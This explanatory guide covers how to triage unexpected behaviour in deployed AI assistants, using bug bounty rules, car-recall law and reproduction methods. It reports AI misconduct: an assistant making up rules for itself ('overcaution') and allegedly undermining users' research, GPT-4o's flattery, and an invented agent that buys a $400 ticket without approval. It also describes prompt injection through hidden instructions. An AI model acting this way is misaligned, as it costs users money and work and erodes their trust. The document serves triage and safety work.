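# How to tell a safety-relevant design flaw from a harmless quirk in a deployed AI assistant

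## What makes an unexpected behaviour a safety matter

Companies test AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before release, but the public still runs into behaviour that nobody planned. Some of it is trivial, like the habit some of OpenAI's models developed of bringing up goblins, but some is more serious, like the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Someone has to decide whether each report describes a safety problem or a matter of taste or polish. That decision affects how fast engineers respond, whether a new model is released on schedule and sometimes whether a regulator hears about it.

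An *unexpected behaviour* is something a deployed assistant does that its users or makers did not foresee, whether or not the behaviour is harmful. An assistant is "deployed" if people outside its company are using it.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

The core of an AI assistant is a model, a large neural network that developers train on text and then adjust until its replies are useful. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, says that developers grow such systems more than they build them. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), researchers set the conditions but can't always predict the structure or abilities that emerge. That unpredictability alone would lead to unexpected behaviour.

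Users never interact with the model alone, though. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), tools such as a browser or an email account, some memory of earlier exchanges, and an interface. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) similarly divides agents, which are assistants that plan and act in a loop until a task is done, into four parts. These are the model, the tools, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, and the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can access. An agent's behaviour depends on all four. An attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool, and the same agent poses different risks on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

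A run of complaints in spring 2026 shows how far from the model a fault can lie. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, said that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the trouble to three changes in the surrounding product:

- On March 4, engineers lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.
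- On March 26, they shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
- On April 16, they added a line to the system prompt capping the length of replies. In later tests with and without individual lines of the prompt, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

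Outside developers who called the same models directly had none of these problems.

The April change was meant to make Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest model, less wordy. Anthropic called the wordiness a "behavioral quirk", but it also helped the model on hard problems, and the attempt to reduce it made the assistant worse at writing code. Removing a harmless quirk can do more harm than leaving it alone, which is one reason to sort reports carefully before fixing anything.

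An assistant's name therefore identifies very little. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

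### Quirk, flaw, risk, hazard, incident

An invented case can carry the main definitions. Suppose a company runs an assistant that makes appointments.

A *quirk* is an unexpected behaviour that may annoy or amuse but has no credible path to harm. For example, an assistant might end every reply with a remark about the weather for no known reason.

The assistant also writes "Booked!" as soon as it sends a request, before the other side accepts. It learned to do this because the company trained it with a reward signal, a score that makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and quick, cheerful confirmations scored well. This is a *design flaw*, a property of a system's training, configuration or construction that makes a harmful behaviour recur.

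The flaw creates a *design risk*, the possibility of harm, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. In this case, somebody may rely on a booking that doesn't exist. The risk exists from the day of release, even if every booking in the first month goes through.

A *hazard* is a set of conditions that could lead to harm. One exists when a patient who needs dialysis three times a week uses the assistant to book treatment at a clinic whose booking system occasionally rejects requests. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred. One would occur here if the system rejected a request but the assistant told the patient "Booked!", and the patient arrived to find no machine free and ended up in hospital.

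Other authors define these terms differently. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, covering any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, even an unwritten one. They count the violation itself as an incident. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, which has worked on shared definitions for regulators, reserves "AI incident" for events that cause actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that is only potentially harmful an AI hazard. Suppose the appointment assistant skips a confirmation step that its own rules require, and the user likes the result. Longpre and colleagues would record an incident, while the OECD would record at most a hazard. The broader usage is more practical for a company, because the company then records the event before anyone gets hurt.

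### Two ways of ranking a problem

Usability research, the study of how easily people can use a product, has ranked problems for decades. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, defined severity as the expected impact on users. A major problem could seriously confuse people or lead them to use the system wrongly, while a minor one slowed or inconvenienced them. He rated it a major problem that a caller to a telephone banking service could enter both accounts and the amount for a $1,000 transfer, confirm it, and only then hear that they had no access to the function. A menu that skipped from option 1 to option 3 was a minor problem. Nielsen counted 59 major problems and 152 minor ones across six interfaces, and acknowledged that he had classified them by considered judgement, without measurements.

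His better-known scale has five grades. Princeton's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout*, a course document adapted from Nielsen's own article, gives them roughly as follows:

- 0: not a usability problem at all
- 1: cosmetic, to fix only if the project has time to spare
- 2: minor, low priority
- 3: major, high priority
- 4: catastrophe, to fix before the product goes out

A grade 4 problem is *launch-blocking*, meaning the company may not release the product until it has resolved the problem. The evaluator chooses a grade by considering how common the problem is (frequency), how hard users find it to overcome (impact), and whether it keeps bothering them once they know about it or they can get round it (persistence).

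Nielsen's scale has weaknesses. Herr, Baumgartner and Gross (2016), in *Evaluating Severity Rating Scales for Heuristic Evaluation*, had 103 people rate 32 typical interface problems, each person using one of three scales. Converted to a range of 0 to 100, ratings on Nielsen's scale averaged 64, against 55 on a plain minor-moderate-major scale and 56 on one that scored seven factors separately. The difference was no longer significant when they left out the "not a problem" ratings, so the layout of the scale probably explains much of it. The seven-factor scale came closest to the reference ratings, though those came from only two experts. Participants still preferred Nielsen's scale. A more basic objection is that Nielsen's scale combines several judgements into one number, so a 3 might describe a problem that is common and irritating or one that is rare and ruinous.

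Safety engineers start with the harm that could happen and then ask how probable it is. They don't count how tiresome a system is to use. The OECD describes risk as a function of the harm and its probability, and gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby.

The two methods rate the premature "Booked!" differently. If it is false once in 500 bookings, a usability specialist would call the problem rare. It's also easy to overcome, since a user who notices can book again in seconds, and not very persistent, since people learn to check. That makes it a 2 on Nielsen's scale, perhaps a 1. A safety engineer would begin with the dialysis patient, who has no reason to doubt a confirmation and could die from missing a session. At a million bookings a week, 2,000 confirmations are false. If one in a thousand of those concerns treatment that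 somebody cannot safely miss, the assistant endangers two people every week. The weather remark endangers nobody, but it could plausibly earn a 3 on Nielsen's scale because it appears in every reply and users can't turn it off.

Much of the disagreement comes from the impact factor, which measures how hard a problem is to overcome. That is a sensible measure when users know they have a problem, but the false booking does harm because users don't notice it. A usability rating also counts how often the behaviour appears, whereas a risk estimate needs to count how often it leads to harm.

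### The same line in car safety

Car regulators have distinguished safety defects from other defects since the 1960s. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a manufacturer to recall vehicles over a safety defect, but it has no jurisdiction over defects that don't affect safety. NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, sets two conditions for a safety defect. The problem must create an unreasonable safety risk, and it must be one that a whole group of vehicles or parts could share because they were designed or made the same way.

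The agency then gives twelve examples of defects that it considers safety-related and five that it does not. The first list includes steering components that break suddenly, accelerators that break or stick, wiring faults that start fires, windshield wipers that fail and jacks that collapse on the person underneath. The second has air conditioners and radios that don't work properly, paint blemishes, rust on nonstructural panels, excessive oil consumption and ordinary wear of parts such as batteries and brake pads.

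Loss of vehicle control is a recurring theme in the first list. Three of the twelve entries mention it explicitly (broken steering, cracked wheels and critical components that come apart), and a sticking accelerator has much the same effect. Excessive oil consumption, on the second list, is persistent and expensive, and an owner might well consider it worse than a faulty wiper, but it doesn't make a crash more likely in the way that a windshield the driver can't see through does. Worn brake pads are dangerous, but they are also on the second list because owners expect the wear and can deal with it in time.

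NHTSA (2016) extended this reasoning to automated driving and confirmed that software counts as vehicle equipment. A defect normally poses an unreasonable risk if it is likely to cause a non-negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number is enough. A defect that causes loss of vehicle control may be safety-related "per se", regardless of how many injuries the agency expects. If engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has failed yet. NHTSA assesses less clear-cut complaints with a risk matrix, which is part of the screening procedure behind its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020).

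Some usability problems are safety matters. NHTSA describes an electronic gear lever that gives the driver no feel for which gear the car is in, so the driver may get out wrongly believing it is in park. If the car doesn't guard against that foreseeable mistake, the design may be an unreasonable risk. CBS News' *Tesla recalls 2.2 million cars* covers a 2024 recall over the type size of the brake, park and antilock warning lights. The type size breached a federal standard, so NHTSA did not have to find a defect, but the recall notice also gave the safety reason that hard-to-read lights increase the risk of a crash.

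These rules already cover AI behaviour in driverless cars. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive that same day, and this single event led its safety board to decide on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles, all with the defect, and gives the danger as loss of vehicle control. In November, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep going. The company said those events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

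Both halves of NHTSA's definition carry over to assistants. The group condition is usually easy to meet because a company serves the same model and system prompt to many people, although chance variation and personal memory mean that not all of them will see the behaviour. The counterpart of vehicle control is *user control*, the user's ability to notice a behaviour, refuse it, stop it and undo its effects. Usability specialists also value this control, and one of Nielsen's principles calls for a clearly marked emergency exit. However, Nielsen found that three evaluators working separately would together catch only 40% of the problems with missing exits, compared with 54% to 68% for most other kinds of problem. Evaluators who give a general severity rating are therefore likely to miss a loss of control unless someone checks for it separately.

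### The questions in order

The US vehicle safety statute covers accidents, injury and death. An AI assistant can also harm people's finances, privacy or judgement, so whoever receives a report has more kinds of harm to consider. Severity comes before frequency because a grave hazard is still a safety matter when few cases are reported. NHTSA likewise may give less weight to rarity when a defect causes fires or stalling engines.

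1. Is the report about safety, security or quality, and how urgent is it? This first sorting is *triage*.
2. What did the system do, and did the cause lie in the model, the system prompt, a tool, the memory or the interface?
3. If the behaviour leads to harm, how bad is the harm? This is its *severity*.
4. How often does the behaviour occur, and out of how many replies, tasks or users? This is its *frequency*.
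5. Can the user notice it, refuse it, stop it and undo what it did?
6. Do severity, frequency and user control together make it a safety matter, and is it launch-blocking?
7. Should the company hold the release, patch the system, roll it back or leave it alone?
8. Does the law treat the behaviour as a defect, or oblige the company to report it?

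## Sorting a report into safety, security or quality

A company that runs an AI assistant usually has more than one place to send reports about it. The security team handles weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and the safety team handles harmful behaviour, whether or not there is an attacker. All other reports concern quality and go to the people who maintain the product, often through a feedback button. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report.

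The choice of queue matters because each has its own rules, and the most visible difference is money. Many companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding faults. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional security flaw, and up to $172,000 with bonuses. Its separate bounty for safety problems opened in March 2026 with a top reward of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Criminals also buy security flaws, and a company may have to compete with them, so the gap doesn't prove that engineers care less about safety reports.

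Security reports have other advantages, though. OpenAI (2025) uses CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, to record important security flaws in the software it distributes, but its policy doesn't cover model behaviour such as hallucinations. Anthropic promises in its policy to acknowledge a report of a potential vulnerability within three business days, but for safety problems with its models the policy just gives an email address. The choice of queue therefore often determines how seriously a company takes a report before anyone has estimated the harm.

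### What makes a report a security matter

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has the simplest rule. A weakness in an AI system is a security vulnerability if someone can exploit it to expose private data (confidentiality), alter something without permission (integrity) or stop the system working (availability). Red Hat rates these flaws from Low to Critical. If unexpected behaviour causes none of these harms and falls outside the model's documented purpose, Red Hat calls it "AI safety" and doesn't treat it as a vulnerability.

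This rule sorts reports by how the harm comes about, regardless of how severe it is. On Red Hat's scale, a flaw that lets someone make a model stop responding is a Moderate vulnerability. A model encouraging a suicidal user to go ahead is a safety issue, which the scale does not rate.

Microsoft publishes a longer set of criteria, called a bug bar, which rates security flaws mostly by what an attacker gains. In prompt injection, a common attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. If this lets the attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, the flaw is Critical when the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important when the victim has to click at least once.

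Microsoft puts harmful content in a separate table with eleven categories, including weapons, self-harm, biased treatment and offensive language. It marks these reports only as in or out of scope for investigation, with no severity level. How detailed the reply was and whether the information was already available affect only whether a report is in scope. A reply full of slurs can therefore get the same label as one that explains how to make a nerve agent. Microsoft says this is how it classifies content issues "at this stage", so it may add severity ratings later.

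Google's current bug bounty programme for AI products began in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval or steal the model itself, among others. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions, and "alignment issues", where a model behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Google asks people to report these through each product's feedback function, with details of the model and the context. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, reporters must also verify the problem themselves and show a clear threat.

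Anthropic makes a similar division. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 covers infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. But Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many prompts, if it extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) made its private biology bounty permanent in July and raised the reward to $50,000. Content problems can get a well-funded queue, but so far mainly where the company has decided in advance that the result could be catastrophic.

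### OpenAI's safety queue

Under its older security bounty rules, OpenAI directed all reports of model safety problems to a separate feedback form on model behaviour. It explained that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk without being security vulnerabilities. It has three categories:

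- **Agents.** This covers text from an outsider that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The category also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and any other potentially harmful action if the report shows "plausible and material harm".
- **Proprietary information.** An example is a reply that reveals confidential details related to the model's reasoning.
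- **Account and platform integrity.** An example is a way to evade a ban or get round controls on automated use.

Only the agent category is mainly about harm to users. OpenAI will consider other reports case by case if they show a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. The exclusion is sensible because a user who works to make an assistant swear has usually lost nothing, and a recipe that is already online adds little danger. But it leaves unclear how OpenAI would treat a report of an assistant insulting people who did nothing to provoke it. Microsoft, by contrast, lists offensive language as an area of concern regardless of what causes it.

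The 50% bar is harder to defend as a measure of danger. Suppose an attacker emails hidden instructions to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, and the attack works 10% of the time. It hijacks 1,000 agents but falls far short of the bar. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high, since the right vulnerability can do substantial damage even if it is reproducible in only one scenario. The post counts only six rewarded reports in OpenAI's programme, with a recent average payout of $250, the minimum. The low number of rewards might mean that the rules are too strict or that few researchers know about the programme, but the writer thinks it most likely means that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust.

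OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage the programme's reports and can pass them to each other. This is worth copying because a report sent to the wrong one of these two queues can still get a proper review.

### A ticket nobody approved

An invented report shows how these rules work in a harder case. A user asks an agent to find cheap flights to Lisbon. The agent finds one, then uses the card details saved in the user's account to buy a non-refundable $400 ticket without asking for approval. No attacker is involved, and the airline's website works normally.

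Red Hat doesn't sell a travel agent of this kind, and the other companies' products differ, but suppose that each company had made this one and applied its published rules:

| Rules | Where the report probably lands | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety bounty, or product feedback | The harm is plausible and the fix is clear, but there is no attacker |
| Microsoft | Between queues | There is no attacker, and no content category covers a purchase |
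| Red Hat | "AI safety", without a severity rating | Nobody exploited a weakness |
| Google | In-product feedback | The bounty covers attacks, and this is closer to an alignment issue |
| Anthropic | The email address for model safety | The bounty covers infrastructure and code |

OpenAI's answer is the least certain. Its announcement seems to cover the ticket, because an agent took a harmful action and $400 is a material loss to most people. However, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* describes more detailed rules, which require that an attacker be able to abuse the problem. OpenAI also refuses to pay for "general product improvements", and adding a confirmation step before purchases could look like one. But the Effective Altruism Forum contributor reads the detailed rules as covering agents that use tools without the user's proper understanding or confirmation,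 which matches the ticket exactly.

A triager could get past the attacker requirement by asking whether a dishonest ticket seller could exploit an agent that buys without approval. The seller probably could, but the report might still fail on reproducibility. If the agent makes an unapproved purchase once in every 200 searches, the user probably can't reproduce it consistently. According to the same contributor, OpenAI accepts exploits that work only some of the time if the result is serious, but the researcher has to prove that the failure wasn't a fluke. That is hard for an ordinary customer who has only a receipt and a screenshot.

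The other companies' rules have gaps too. Microsoft can classify unlisted problems at its discretion, so someone there could handle the report, but the bug bar doesn't specify who. Under Red Hat's definition, unexpected behaviour is a safety issue only if it falls outside the purpose given in the model's documentation. If that documentation lists buying tickets as an intended use, the purchase may not count as a safety issue either.

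A company can also hold users responsible for problems that result from a setting they turned on. For example, Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software on the computer may then run the edited files. Under Anthropic's policy, the user who turned on the mode is responsible for this. By the same reasoning, a company could hold a traveller responsible for an unwanted ticket because they had once ticked a box allowing automatic payments, even if they never expected the agent to buy a ticket during a search.

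Suppose the travel site contained hidden instructions for the agent to buy the ticket. The traveller loses the same $400, but the report is now a security matter. Under Microsoft's rules it could be rated Critical or Important, and Google's programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. OpenAI would accept it if the attack worked at least half the time. The code-hosting site GitHub might reject it. In a table of common scenarios, GitHub's *Raising the bar* makes users responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool.

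The harm is equally severe in both versions of the story, and only the cause differs. Security teams need to know the cause because engineers stop an attack differently from a bad behavior that the model learned in training. But a company that judges how serious a report is by whether an attacker was involved will underrate the harm that its assistant causes without one.

### Why companies keep the scope narrow

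One reason is the volume of reports. Submissions to GitHub grew significantly over a year, with a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and it gives branded merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings that lead to a fix. It has also split its programme into a public scheme and a private one, as Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Google went further and suspended its bounty for open-source software. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, writes that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, and that Google has promised an update in early 2027. These were all security programmes with fairly strict rules, so a paid programme that accepted reports of any odd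 chatbot behaviour would presumably attract even more submissions.

Companies also want reports that engineers can act on. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* covers the first year of rewards for AI bugs, starting in October 2023. Google received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, about the same rate as in its other programmes. Google excluded jailbreaks from the programme for several reasons. They typically affect only the session of the user who tries them, which makes their impact hard to assess. It's hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters if only the first reporter gets paid. There may also be infinitely many of them, so no fix would ever be complete.

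Google's staff had trouble reproducing even well-written reports with video evidence. The same prompt can produce different replies, and related models differ in subtle ways. If staff try a prompt and don't see the failure, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter made one, or the failure occurs only about once in a hundred attempts.

Rare failures take many attempts to reproduce, which pushes companies towards a high bar. If a failure occurs half the time, an engineer who tries five times has a 97% chance of seeing it. If it occurs once in a hundred attempts, the engineer needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance, and a similar number after the fix to be reasonably confident that it worked. A company can automate those attempts for a chatbot's replies, but this is much harder when each attempt involves an agent, a live website and a credit card.

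These are good reasons not to pay for every report, but weaker reasons not to accept one. Duplicates are a nuisance for a bounty that rewards the first reporter, but fifty complaints about unapproved tickets are useful evidence that the problem is common. And although the ticket affected only one user's session, that user lost $400.

### The case for accepting every report

Longpre and colleagues make the fullest argument for broad intake. The 12 reporting systems in their survey belong to AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. The 49 experts, whom they consulted between June and August 2025, came from 32 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the experts were security researchers, who tried out early versions of a new form by filing real flaws that they had found before. The study identified five recurring problems:

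- Many researchers didn't know that the reporting channels existed, or which one applied. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
- The systems accepted different kinds of problem and classified them in incompatible ways.
- The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, with no common standard for which details to collect.
- There was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect several companies' models.
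- Few systems gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, where even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

The experts disagreed about how much a form should require, because people who file reports wanted it short and people who receive them wanted enough detail to investigate. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, is meant to satisfy both. It accepts reports of any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The answers to the other two determine which fields appear next. Only six fields are compulsory, though a reporter can fill in up to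 30. The reporter can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

The Lisbon ticket is easy to report with this form. The user lost money, so the answer to the first question is yes and the report counts as an incident. The user might also answer yes to the second question because the seller was dishonest, and the form would then add questions about misuse.

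FLARE-AI has not yet been shown to make companies respond better. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the system increases reporting or speeds up triage, and the people they consulted came mainly from North America and Europe. A developer that receives a report also doesn't have to act on it, so Google could still treat the ticket as product feedback. The form wouldn't do much to reduce the many worthless submissions either, because a language model can fill in six compulsory fields as easily as it can write an email.

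A company could accept every report through one form, sort the reports with a few early questions, and pay bounties only for problems that researchers can reproduce and engineers can fix. The sorting should depend on possible harm as well as on whether there is an attacker. When a triager can't tell whether a report is about safety or quality, it makes sense to send it to the safety queue first. If it turns out to describe a quirk, a reviewer has lost a few minutes, whereas a hazard reported to the quality queue may keep affecting users while the report waits behind complaints about tone.

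Staff who read product feedback also need a way to send reports to the safety team. OpenAI's published arrangement covers transfers between its safety and security bounties, but a traveller with an unwanted ticket is more likely to press a feedback button than to apply to either. If staff can't forward that feedback, the safety queue's rules won't apply to it.

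## Establishing what the system did and why

Once a report reaches the right team, someone has to find out what the assistant did and which part of the system caused it. The repair depends on the cause. If a server is faulty, for example, rewriting the assistant's instructions or retraining the model won't fix it. The cause can also change how seriously the company takes a report, because a harmless oddity sometimes has a cause that could do harm elsewhere.

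### Recording the conditions and repeating the prompt

An investigator first needs to know which model and version the user had, with which settings, and how the request reached the model. The route mattered in one of three faults that affected Anthropic's servers in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for an upcoming feature that would let it take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% for customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% for those who used it through Google's.

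The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a message had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages usually went there too. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

The date and the age of the session also matter, as Claude Code's forgetfulness in idle sessions showed. The most useful record is the conversation itself, but engineers may not have it. Anthropic's privacy controls limit its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, which hindered the 2025 investigation.

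The next step is to repeat the prompt. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the more likely ones. A single reply therefore shows that a behaviour is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens or what triggers it. The investigator runs the prompt many times under the reported conditions and equally often under different ones, then compares how often the behaviour occurs in each case.

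Small differences take many runs to detect. Suppose an assistant passes 80% of coding tasks and a new system prompt lowers that to 77%. A tester would need about 2,900 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. In several weeks of internal testing, Anthropic found no sign of trouble with its instruction to keep replies short. InfoQ (2026) attributes this to a set of tests too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality.

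When the system is an agent, the investigator also has to repeat its actions safely. To study the unapproved Lisbon ticket, the company could build a copy of the airline's website that takes no money and run the search 10,000 times. If the agent buys a ticket without asking once in every 200 searches, about 50 of those runs will end in an unapproved purchase.

### Changing one part at a time

That rate gives the investigator something to compare against. The next step is to change one part of the system, leave the rest alone and run the searches again:

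- **Model:** use the previous version of the model.
- **System prompt:** remove one line at a time, a method that engineers call ablation.
- **Tools:** replace the payment tool with one whose description says more clearly that it spends money.
- **Memory:** start with no record of earlier conversations.
- **Interface and servers:** send the same request directly to the model, outside the travel product, and then through a different cloud service.

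Suppose the purchases fall from 50 to 5 when the investigator removes a line telling the agent to finish tasks without unnecessary questions. That line is probably the main cause, but the remaining five purchases still need an explanation.

This method only works if the test conditions match the user's. When Anthropic's engineers tried to reproduce the forgetfulness in Claude Code, two unrelated experiments interfered. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public has.

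Outsiders can sometimes work out part of what happened from their own records. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of her session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had shifted from studying a problem before changing code to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's account, although, as InfoQ points out, that account doesn't confirm all of her claims. An audit like this can help engineers decide which update to suspect by showing when behaviour changed, but it can't identify the cause.

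Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that act together. The instruction to keep replies short reduced coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. Two faults can also hide each other, as in the most obscure of the 2025 server problems. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the chips) converted some of the operations to 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps then ranked different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes excluded the most probable token. Engineers had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

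In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to deal with the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

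Anthropic confirmed this bug in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but reversed the change there anyway. That was sensible, because tests could easily miss such an erratic fault and the older code was still available.

None of the three faults came from anything Claude had learned, although from the outside they looked like a model getting worse. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which a user could easily have taken for a quirk of the model. It also caused obvious syntax errors in code. If an investigator had dismissed the stray characters as a quirk, these more damaging errors would have continued.

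### Asking the assistant to explain itself

An assistant's own explanation of why it misbehaved is weak evidence. In November 2026, several people accused Claude of sabotaging their work. As Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models undermine machine-learning research "at every stage" and then admit to a mistake without explaining it. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating startup, claimed that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore his users' preferences about skin tone, and published extracts from its logs.

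According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, Drew Breunig, the founder of another startup, objected that questioning the model proves nothing, because a model nearly always apologises after a session goes badly, even if it made the right decision. Logs of what the agent did are better evidence. If Kozloski's logs show Claude adding a rule, they help establish that it did so, but not why.

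Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He attributed part of the trouble to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in more than one model and in its own work. But Arbus said that Anthropic had deliberately limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. In June, the company had also briefly applied hidden restrictions to research requests sent to an earlier model, Fable 5.

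A researcher whose project went wrong in November could therefore have run into a self-imposed rule, a skill that Anthropic had weakened or an ordinary mistake, and might reasonably have suspected another hidden restriction. Experiments can help distinguish these causes. If the trouble appears in long sessions but not in fresh ones, a self-imposed rule is the more likely cause, especially if the trouble stops when the user follows Anthropic's advice and asks Claude to review its own rules and drop the unnecessary ones. If Claude fails at AI research from the first message but does equally hard work in other fields, that suggests a restriction or a weakened skill. An outsider would struggle to tell those two apart because both make the answers worse in the same subject, but Anthropic can check its own servers.

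### What the assistant was supposed to do

After finding the cause, the investigator has to compare the behaviour with what the company intended. Some companies publish a general standard for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree. It also instructs models not to flatter people, and the withdrawn GPT-4o update plainly did. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness when they conflict.

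These documents are most useful when a behaviour clearly contradicts them, because nobody can then defend the behaviour as a design choice. They are less useful for particular products because their rules are general. A rule about respecting the user's wishes, for example, doesn't settle whether an AI travel agent may spend $400 without asking. Product documentation is more specific and may say that the agent can buy tickets. But the company writes it, often to describe what the product can do, and most users never read it.

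The company should also compare what the agent did with what a reasonable user would expect, given what the product told them and what they asked for. Somebody who asks for cheap flights expects a list of flights. The company can test this by showing the screen and the request to people who haven't used the product and asking what they expect to happen next. If hardly anyone predicts a purchase, the agent has violated a reasonable expectation by making one, even if its documentation allows it.

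Users' expectations can lead a company to reverse a decision it made openly. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level because at the higher level the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. It announced the change inside the product and later added notices reminding users that they could change the setting, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change about a month later and said it had been the wrong trade-off.

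Whether a behaviour was intended therefore determines who has to act, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour is safe. Engineers can repair an unintended behaviour, while someone with authority over the product has to reconsider an intended one. The hidden limits on Fable 5 worked as Anthropic meant them to. They altered some answers about language-model research, without telling the user, to stop competitors from using the model to build rival systems. A user who relied on an altered answer had no way of knowing that anything was wrong with it. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the limits after two days and replaced them with a mechanism that notifies the user. Arbus acknowledged that concealing the limits had been a mistake.

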